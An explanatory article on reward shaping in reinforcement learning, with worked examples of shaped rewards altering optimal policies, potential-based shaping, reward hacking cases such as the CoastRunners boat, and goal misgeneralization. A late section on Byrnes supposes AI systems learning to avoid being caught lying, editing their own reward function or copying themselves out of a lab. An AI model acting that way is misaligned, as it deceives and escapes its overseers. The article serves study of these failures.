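# Shaped rewards as task definitions: how reward specification fails in reinforcement learning

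## Reward functions, tasks and shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The designer writes a rule, called the reward function, that assigns the rewards. The agent tries different actions without being shown the correct ones, and the learning algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high total reward more frequent. The method has produced strong backgammon and Go programs, and engineers use it to control robots. It depends on the reward function because no other part of the set-up represents what the designer wants.

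Suppose a designer wants a warehouse robot to drive to a loading dock, and the reward function gives 10 points on arrival, which ends the run. At first the robot drives at random and almost never arrives, so it learns almost nothing. The usual route passes through a certain doorway, so the designer adds a reward of 2 points each time the robot enters it. The robot now quickly learns to find the doorway. But going through once and driving on to the dock gives 12 points in total, while repeatedly backing out and re-entering gives 14 by the seventh entry, and the robot can continue after that. The robot ends up going in and out of the doorway instead of driving to the dock, even though the designer added the doorway reward to help it get there.

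The learning algorithm worked correctly, because it found the behaviour with the highest total reward. The designer meant the reward of 2 as a hint, but the algorithm had no way to treat it as one. Rewarding only the first entry would stop this loop, but the reward could still lead the agent through the doorway when a shorter route avoids it.

Such cases arise because designers often reward means as well as ends, a habit that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Designers do this because an agent learns faster from frequent rewards than from rare ones. The paper's example has three states. The agent must pass through the middle state to reach the goal, each step there has a reward of −1 by the designer's own standard, and a long wait follows every visit to the goal. If the reward function instead gives a modest positive reward for the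 middle state, and the wait is long enough, the agent does best under that reward function by staying in the middle state forever.

The *true reward* represents what the designer wants for its own sake, which in the warehouse is arrival at the dock. The *proxy reward* is the reward the agent trains on. A *shaped reward* adds rewards for progress towards the goal, such as the doorway reward. These added rewards can turn the task into a different one, and whether they do can depend on the building as much as on the rewards themselves.

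### States, returns and values

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, introduce the basic terms with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, which for this robot is whether its battery is high or low. The *actions* are what it can do: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. The *dynamics* are the rule by which actions change the state, and they may involve chance. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high with some probability and low otherwise, and a search on a low battery may drain it completely. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time somebody has to rescue it. Together, the states, actions, dynamics and rewards form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present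 state and action.

A reward function assigns each step a number that may depend on the state, the action or the next state. Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of this number as outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's casing. They do this because the reward defines the task, which the agent must not be able to change at will.

What the agent maximises is the sum of rewards over time, the *return*. In most formulations later rewards count for less:

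return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward, and it depends on the policy, because a good starting point is worth little to an agent that wanders off. The *optimal value*, written V*, assumes the best policy. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman optimality equation, which makes small problems solvable by hand:

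V*(s) = the largest, over the available actions, of the expected value of [r + γV*(s′)]

where r is the reward for the step and s′ the state it leads to. In words, a state is worth what its best action earns at once plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. The *advantage* of an action is the bracketed quantity for that action minus V*(s). It is zero for the best action and negative for the others, so it measures how much the agent loses by taking that action once and behaving perfectly afterwards.

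Much of what goes wrong with shaping starts with confusing reward and value. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a small grid. The agent receives a reward of 10 whenever it leaves one square and 5 whenever it leaves another, and each square sends it to a fixed square elsewhere. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the first square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent lands near the edge of the grid, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. The second has a value of 5.3, more than its reward, because the agent lands somewhere with better prospects. Likewise, before the designer adds any shaping, the doorway in the warehouse has a reward of zero but a high value, because the dock lies beyond it.

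### Why a reward for success alone is hard to learn from

A reward function is *sparse* if it gives a non-zero reward only rarely, typically at success or failure, and *dense* if it gives informative rewards at most steps. In chess, a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else is sparse. For a walking robot, a reward at every step proportional to its forward motion is dense. A reward that is non-zero at every step is not necessarily dense, because it may not be informative. For example, designers of maze problems often give a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, but this reward is the same in every corridor and so gives no information about where the exit is.

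Until the agent has succeeded once, a sparse reward gives the learning algorithm no basis for preferring one action over another, because every action has earned zero. The agent therefore keeps wandering. Sutton and Barto recall that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the plateau problem in 1961. The time to a first success can grow quickly with the size of the task. If an agent in a ring of ten rooms goes left, goes right or stays put with equal chance, it needs about 38 steps on average to first reach a goal on the far side. In a ring of 100 rooms, it needs 3,750. Tasks can be much harder than this, since an agent in a ring can walk back after a wrong turn. If success takes twenty correct choices in a row between two options, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, a random agent needs about a million attempts on average.

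Even when the agent first reaches the goal, the single reward at the end does not show which of its many choices helped. In the simplest algorithms, which update one step at a time, value spreads backwards slowly. The last state before the goal gains value first, then the state before that one gains value on some later visit, and so on back to the start.

### Where the word comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training, where trainers met the same difficulty. B. F. Skinner had written about rewarding successive approximations to a desired behaviour in 1938. But according to *A day of great illumination* (Peterson, 2004), he did not shape a response by hand until 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. As Sutton and Barto retell Skinner's account, he and his colleagues wanted a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe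 to reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything that faintly resembled one, at first perhaps just a look at the ball, and then only responses increasingly close to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball off the walls of the box.

Skinner withdrew each early reward, such as the one for looking, once it had served its purpose, and by the end the pigeon had to swipe to earn a reward. Sutton and Barto recommend the same procedure for machines, starting with a reward signal that is easy to earn and changing it in stages to the one the designer cares about. Much of the reinforcement learning literature instead uses "shaping" for extra rewards that the designer adds to the reward function and leaves there. This second sense is the relevant one for the warehouse robot, whose doorway reward is never withdrawn. Permanent rewards can be harmless, and one family of them,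 potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but the designer has to build them that way.

### Two jobs for one number

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, describes reward shaping as an overloading of the reward function. Designers use it both to specify how they will judge performance and to steer the agent towards the behaviour they want. The agent receives only the sum, so it cannot separate the part that defines the goal from the part meant to guide the agent there.

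A lecture slide from the University of Edinburgh gives a chess example. Alongside the sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it lists "breadcrumbs": 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. Without discounting, an agent that captures the queen, both bishops and all eight pawns and then draws the game collects 1.7, more than the 1 it would collect for a quick checkmate with no captures.

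Sutton and Barto use chess to warn against rewarding subgoals. If the agent is rewarded for taking pieces, they write, it might find a way to take them even when doing so loses the game. They advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and to put knowledge about how to achieve it in the agent's initial policy or initial estimate of the value function. For example, a designer who thinks a doorway is a good place for a robot to be can give the doorway a high initial value estimate. Experience can correct that estimate if it is wrong, but it can't correct a mistaken reward, because the algorithm uses the reward to correct its estimates.

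This seems to me-too-easy advice to anyone who has watched a robot fail to learn, and few practitioners follow it strictly.

Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from this principle. One agent in the textbook earns a bonus for trying moves it has not tried for a long time, which rewards a way of learning.

The textbook also makes a more serious qualification, that an agent with limited time, computing power or information may be unable to reach the designer's goal whatever its reward. Sutton and Barto cite experiments in which such an agent came closer to that goal by pursuing a different one. They compare this with taste: animals cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved a liking for certain flavours, which works tolerably well until their surroundings differ from those of their ancestors. This supports putting guidance into the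 reward, especially for weak learners, but the guidance then depends on an environment in which following it still leads to the goal.

### The two-route example

As a numerical example, suppose an agent moves through a building with five rooms. It starts in room S and its goal is room G. A short route runs S–L–G and a long route runs S–R1–R2–G. The agent can move in both directions between neighbouring rooms or wait where it is. Every move succeeds. The true reward is 10 for entering G, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

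The optimal values follow by working backwards from the goal:

- G is worth 0. The 10 is for entering the room, and once the agent is inside there is nothing left to earn.
- L and R2 are each one step from G, so each is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.
- R1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, by way of R2.
- S offers a choice. Going to L is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going to R1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The best policy takes the short route, and S is worth 9.

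The same sums give the advantage of every action.

| Room | Optimal value | Best action (advantage 0) | Advantages of the other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9 | go to L | go to R1: −0.9; wait: −0.9 |
| L | 10 | go to G | wait: −1; go back to S: −1.9 |
| R1 | 9 | go to R2 | go back to S: −0.9; wait: −0.9 |
| R2 | 10 | go to G | wait: −1; go back to R1: −1.9 |
| G | 0 | none, the episode is over | none |

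From S, setting out on the long route is exactly as bad as standing still for one step, because the long route is one step longer. From R1, the goal is two steps away through R2 and three steps away back through S.

The preference for the short route comes entirely from the discount factor. With γ = 1, both routes would be worth 10, and delay would not reduce the return as long as the agent eventually reached G. Sutton and Barto pose a similar puzzle about a maze robot that receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. A slow escape earns the same return as a fast one, so the reward function does not specify that the robot should escape quickly.

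With γ = 0.9, the agent has a small incentive to take the short route. The goal reward is 10, and from S the short route is worth 9 and the long route 8.1. If the designer decides that R1 is a useful checkpoint and adds a reward of 1 for entering it, the long route is worth 9.1 from S, more than the short route's 9.

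## In what sense a reward function defines a task

With the added reward of 1 for entering R1, an agent that learns well will take the long route. It is natural to say that the designer has changed the agent's task. LessWrong's *Reward Functions*, an entry in that forum's wiki, gives the usual view, on which a reward function "essentially encodes the goals and preferences we want the AI to optimize for". But this view runs together three different claims:

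- The reward function defines the training problem, meaning which policies score best in training.
- The reward function defines what the designer wants.
- The reward function defines what the trained agent will pursue, including in situations that training never covered.

The claim about the training problem is true more or less by definition, given a fixed environment and discount factor. The claim about the designer fails in the two-route example, because the designer wants the agent in G and doesn't value visits to R1 for their own sake. The claim about the trained agent can fail even when the reward function is flawless.

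### When two reward functions set the same task

To say that a shaped reward has changed the training problem, one needs a criterion for when two reward functions set the same problem. Researchers use at least three:

- Same optimal policies: whatever is best under one reward function is best under the other.
- Same ordering: any two policies, including bad ones, rank the same way under both.
- Same returns: every possible run through the environment collects the same return under both.

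Two reward functions that give every policy the same return also rank policies in the same order, and two that rank policies in the same order have the same optimal policies, but neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose the designer gives only 0.5 for entering R1. From S, the long route is then worth 0.5 + 8.1 = 8.6 and the short route is still worth 9, so the best policy hasn't changed. A dithering policy tosses a fair coin in S, waits on heads and goes to L on tails. Its value V is the same under both rewards and satisfies V = 0.5 × 0.9V + 0.5 × 9, which gives about 8.18. Dithering is therefore better than the long route under the true reward, where the long route is worth 8.1, but worse under the shaped reward, where it is worth 8.6. The two reward functions have the same best policy but rank the two worse policies differently, which matters for any agent that stops learning before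 it reaches the best policy.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a similar reason for caring about more than the best policy. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire, a task defined only as "reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still, because both are suboptimal. They therefore define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of the paths an agent might take.

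*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if a designer can get from one to the other by combining multiplication by a positive constant, potential-based shaping, and redistribution. Redistribution means raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another so that the action's average reward stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential-based shaping shifts every return from a given starting state by the same constant, so it can change the returns but not the ranking of policies.

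All of this holds only for a fixed environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that redistribution can give impossible steps any reward. In the five-room building, a wall separates S from G, so a penalty of 1,000 for stepping straight from S to G doesn't change any return. If a builder puts a door in that wall, an optimal agent would use it under the true reward but avoid it under the altered one.

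A smaller change is enough. Suppose the door from S to L starts to jam four times in ten, leaving the agent in S to try again. The short route is now worth about 8.44 under the true reward, still better than the long route's 8.1. But with the reward of 0.5 for entering R1, the long route is worth 8.6 and becomes the better choice. Changing the discount factor can have the same kind of effect. At γ = 0.95 with no jamming, the short route is worth 9.5, and the long route with the added 0.5 is worth 9.525. So without jamming, the reward of 0.5 changes the best policy at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.9.

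It also depends on the size of the goal reward. If the designer had set that at 5 instead of 10, the long route would beat the short one by 4.55 to 4.5. An added reward must meet a much stricter condition if it has to be harmless whatever reward it is added to. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that it must then give every policy the same expected return when it is the only reward, and that an addition that always keeps the optimal policies also always keeps the whole ordering of policies.

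Abel and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the environment, which seems right. They prove that for some tasks and collections of environments, a suitable reward function exists for each environment separately, but no single reward function suits them all. This is a concern for anyone who trains an agent in one environment and deploys it in another, because a designer who does not know the deployment environment may have no correct reward function to write.

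### Alignment belongs to a reward function in an environment

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, took this dependence further. He imagined a reward function that grades only the current image from the agent's camera and always assigns the grade a wise and moral person would give after long thought. The grades still would not settle what the agent should do, because many situations produce the same image. An all-black image, for example, is good or bad depending on what else is going on.

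Suppose the reward is the number of blue pixels in view. If the agent can show itself a solid blue image, the best policy is to do that forever. Otherwise, the best policy may be to go and look at blue objects. The reward function alone doesn't determine the best policy, which also depends on what the agent can do. Turner concluded that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, so the designer has to consider both together.

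He restricted the argument to farsighted agents that see only part of the world and whose reward depends only on what they see at the moment. If the agent sees the whole state, some reward function can always make a chosen policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to do this for any policy that picks one action per state, by giving +1 for that action and −1 for every other. This works whatever the dynamics are, but only because the designer has already solved the problem and written the solution into the rewards. It is the extreme case of rewarding means rather than ends, so if the corridor to L becomes a dead end, the agent still earns +1 for walking into it.

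Turner has since disowned the post because it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now thinks is a mistake about how training works. This is a serious objection to the claim about what trained agents pursue, but it does not affect the claim about which policies score best. That can be worked out by arithmetic, as the jamming door example shows.

### The central argument and its premises

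The case against shaping, put as an argument, is short:

1. Training selects for the reward as written.
2. A shaped reward contains the designer's beliefs about means.
3. So those beliefs become part of the task on which the agent trains.

The premise that training selects for the reward as written is plausible because the learning algorithm has no other signal to learn from. But training can select only among behaviours the agent tries. A warehouse robot can't discover the loop until it happens to back out of the doorway, and training may stop before then. The premise therefore describes a tendency that grows stronger with more training and better exploration, and designers shouldn't rely on weak training to protect them.

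The best-known challenge to it is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the computations for recognising, grasping and binning rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button produces the reward, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to press it.

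In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, without learning a model of the world to plan with. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer gwern still disagreed and holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2025 Turner conceded that language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce thoughts about reward early on.

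The argument about shaping holds whether or not trained agents are reward optimizers. It assumes only that behaviour becomes more frequent when it earns more of the written reward. Each time the robot in the doorway re-enters, it receives a reward, so training strengthens re-entry even if the robot doesn't care about points or represent them at all. Turner also distinguishes an agent that seeks the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way of scoring well. He counts reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what somebody ultimately wants. Practitioners who use shaping plainly don't read their own reward functions that way.

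In the doorway and R1 examples, the shaped reward contains beliefs about means by construction. Marklund and colleagues think this is often true of learned reward functions as well as hand-written ones. Such a belief may be correct. In a building where the only way to G leads through R1, rewarding R1 would do little harm.

The argument is weak in its step to the conclusion. A reward of 0.5 for entering R1 puts the designer's belief into the reward function, but no optimal policy reflects it. In the table of advantages for the two-route example, going to R1 from S has an advantage of −0.9, so a reward below 0.9 leaves the best route from S unchanged and a reward above 0.9 changes it. Potential-based shaping also builds in beliefs, but the rewards it adds cancel out whatever their size. A more careful conclusion is that the designer's beliefs affect the ordering of policies unless the added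 rewards cancel, and affect the optimal policy when those rewards exceed the return lost by acting on the belief.

### When optimising a proxy can make things worse

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy reward and the true reward have no such pair, a change that raises a policy's score under the proxy can never lower its score under the true reward.

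Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is 1 for each. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. That proxy is incomplete but safe, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on it than another is never worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2.

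Ignoring differences in importance works the same way. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy never reverses the true order of two choices. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true values are 2.5 and 3. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that stays in.

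These cases are safe only if the robot doesn't randomise its choices. If it can, even the proxy for attic and bedroom fails. Switching from cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the owner's score from 1.5 to 1. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, in general, when all randomised policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equal.

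This follows from the geometry of expected return, which adds up, over every state and action, the reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are those counts, and each reward function as a direction in which returns increase. If two reward functions have different directions and there are policies on every side of some point, a small change of policy from that point raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. This remains true if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely randomise, because those sets still contain policies on every side of a point. If the set of policies is finite, however, there can be unhackable pairs of reward functions that are neither equivalent nor trivial.

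The reward of 0.5 for entering R1 is thus hackable, even though it preserves the optimal policy. An agent that moves from dithering to the long route gains about 0.42 under the shaped reward and loses about 0.08 under the true one. But the example also shows how strict the definition is, since the loss is small and an agent that keeps improving will find the short route anyway. Skalse, Howe and colleagues say that calling a reward hackable is far from saying it will be hacked, and that a better measure would account for how likely an agent is to pass through the policies in question as it learns.

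They also argue that a reward for a narrow task such as washing dishes, taken as a proxy for everything people value, is bound to be hackable, so reward functions must either encode broad human values or risk being hacked. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because it proves only that a badly ordered pair of policies exists, not how much harm that pair could do or whether training would ever reach it.

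### Wants that no reward function expresses

People who speak of a true reward assume that some reward function captures what the designer wants, but Abel and colleagues show that this can be false. Suppose an agent on a grid, whose state is its position, must always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always north, always east, always south and always west. No Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the current step, makes exactly these four policies optimal. If always-north and always-east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves in every square, so an agent that zigzags between them is optimal too.

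*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states this as an exact condition. A set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function if and only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed menu of permitted actions in each state. "Play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" fails the condition because a menu with all three actions also permits playing rock every time. Such cases also arise by chance. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, nearly every batch of 200 contained some that no reward function could express.

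In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply that a goal is better understood as a preference over histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might go through, than as a preference over policies. They prove that a Markov reward function can represent such a preference exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth says that adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, by a factor that depends only on the added step, but may not reverse it. They trace failures like the zigzag to violations of the fifth axiom. Going east is better than going north if the agent has just gone east and worse if it has just gone north, so the earlier step reverses the preference.

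They also report that adding information to the state can solve the problem. If the state records the direction of the last move as well as the position, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the task. This remedy is convincing for the zigzag but less so elsewhere. For example, maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit is an ordinary engineering goal, and Bowling and colleagues show that it can violate two of the standard axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward number cannot represent goals that a person cannot compare or measure on a common scale. One solution is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that these can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

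Markov reward functions can express both "get to G" and "get to the dock". The trouble in both cases came from the shaping rewards the designer added.

### What the trained agent pursues

A reward function can be correct throughout training without determining which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies competently. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation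 but uses them to pursue a different goal.

The reward function correctly gave nothing to an agent that skipped the coin. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so selecting for one also selected equally for the other.

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to shaping. An agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests is rewarded. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. The agent treated collecting keys as an end in itself, although it had never been rewarded for collecting them. Such behaviour in a trained agent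 therefore does not by itself show that the reward function is at fault.

To tell the two faults apart, one can retrain the agent to optimality in the new environment on the same reward. If the failure persists, the reward is at fault; if it disappears, the reward was adequate and the earlier training had left the goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues do not propose this test, but one of their experiments approximates it. They kept the coin reward and placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much better at going for the coin. By contrast, the two-route agent with a reward of 1 for entering R1 will still take the long route however long it trains in the building, because the written reward favours that route.

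The test is hard to apply in practice because large systems never train to optimality, and an agent may keep failing only because the reward is sparse and it never finds the right behaviour. It is often easier to compare the returns of the intended behaviour and the failure under the written reward in the new environment. If the failure scores higher, more training will not fix it.

Neither method resolves every case. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went to the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, and a reward for reaching yellow lines is consistent with both.

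*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later explained why rare counterexamples in training may not be enough to prevent misgeneralization. It considers training levels where pursuing the wrong goal doesn't lower the return, and *distinguishing* levels, where it can lower the return a lot. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 0.5% of the levels are distinguishing, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.005 on average. Training that accepts any agent within 0.01 of the best possible average return would therefore accept this one. The paper's theorem proves that misgeneralization is possible in such a case, not that it will happen.

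They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. An agent that ignores the coin then meets more and more levels where ignoring it reduces its return. They prove that a policy within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective is within 0.01 of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this type misgeneralized less than agents trained in the standard way, though the methods did not always find such a policy. The guarantee assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. If a shaped reward is wrong there, the same procedure would presumably train the agent to pursue the wrong reward more consistently.

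In December 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, distinguished the two failures by where they arise in an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another, the critic, learns a value function. In specification gaming, the reward function gives positive rewards for behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended. In goal misgeneralization, the fault lies in the learned value function, which the agent uses to evaluate plans. Training makes the value function approximate the rewards, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned values rate the plan to take it as bad, even though the drug would trigger the brain's reward. The reward function can correct the value function only after the agent has acted, and Byrnes worries about plans for which that is too late,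 such as an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory or editing its own reward function.

Byrnes's account also explains why the retraining test can diagnose a failure but not fix it. More training brings the agent's motivations closer to the reward function, which removes misgeneralization but also makes the agent better at exploiting any error in the rewards. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting". Stopping early, or "under-sculpting", leaves more to how the agent happens to generalize. He offers no clean solution.

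He thinks exploitable errors will exist because nearly all reward functions in the literature depend only on outward behaviour. Such a function can penalize lying only when the lie is detected, so he expects agents to learn to avoid getting caught. This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result. If he is right, the fault would be in the reward function, and retraining on the same reward would leave undetected lying in place.

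## Added rewards that preserve the task and added rewards that alter it

In the best-known failures of shaping, the agents did exactly what the reward paid for. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because half of each circle led towards the goal and the other half cost nothing. (Later papers often retell the story with the goal at the centre of the circle.)

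In a second case, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly, according to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024).

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the third, from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

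In each case the agent could collect the same reward repeatedly without getting closer to finishing. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle case to a short row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Every step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step left still earns −1. The agent gains 1 from every round trip, so going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal.

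### A checkpoint bonus in the two-route example

In the two-route example the loop pays only if the bonus is large enough. Suppose the designer gives the agent a bonus b each time it arrives in L from S. An agent that starts in S and goes straight to the goal earns b on the first step and 10 on the second, which makes b + 9 after discounting. An agent that shuttles between S and L forever earns b on every other step:

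b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b / (1 − 0.81) = b / 0.19

Shuttling becomes the better choice once b exceeds about 2.11. With b = 2, going to the goal is worth 11 and shuttling is worth 10.53, so the agent still finishes. With b = 3, going to the goal is worth 12 and shuttling is worth 15.79, so the agent never enters G.

The bonus of 2 is harmless only for an agent that starts in S. From R1, walking forward to G is worth 9, as before. Walking back to S and then going through L is now worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, so an agent that starts in R1 goes back to collect the bonus. This happens for any b above 1. A designer who always tested the agent from S would not see this behavior.

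The limit also depends on the discount factor. For a goal reward of 10, shuttling yields a higher return than reaching the goal when b exceeds 10(1 − γ²)/γ. This limit is about 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and falls to zero as γ approaches 1. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later repetitions of the bonus, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep the agent from the goal.

### Paying for changes in potential

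The bonus for L causes trouble because the agent gains something by entering and loses nothing by leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to balance the two. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designer wants the agent to receive a reward of 3 for entering L. A potential of 3.33 for L and 0 for every other room achieves this, since 0.9 × 3.33 ≈ 3. But the formula also gives a negative reward for staying in L and for leaving it.

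| | Bonus of 3 for entering L from S | Potential of 3.33 for L |
|---|---|---|
| Added reward, S to L | 3 | 3 |
| Added reward, waiting in L | 0 | −0.33 |
| Added reward, L to S | 0 | −3.33 |
| Added reward, L to G | 0 | −3.33 |
| Return from S, short route to G | 12 | 9 |
| Return from S, shuttling forever | 15.79 | 0 |

When the agent leaves L, whichever way it goes, a penalty of 3.33 cancels the earlier bonus of 3. The penalty is larger because it comes one step later, and γ discounts it to 3. Both returns are therefore the same as they would be without shaping.

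A designer can easily get this wrong by rewarding the potential itself rather than changes in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts rewarding the agent at each step for how good its state is with rewarding it for how much its state has improved. If the designer gave a reward of 3 for every step that ended in L, the agent could wait there forever and collect 3/0.1 = 30. For the soccer robot, a potential for being in contact with the ball would add reward for each new touch and subtract reward for each loss of contact, so the robot would gain nothing by vibrating.

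The theorem of Ng and colleagues says that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof that Klassen gives needs one more symbol. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, which is the bracketed quantity in the Bellman equation. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = the expected value of [r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, this time inside the maximum:

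Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = the expected value of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, r + F, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, that equation has only one solution, so Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) is the optimal action value in the shaped problem. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. The best action and every advantage in the table for the two-route example stay the same.

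The same result follows from adding up the shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

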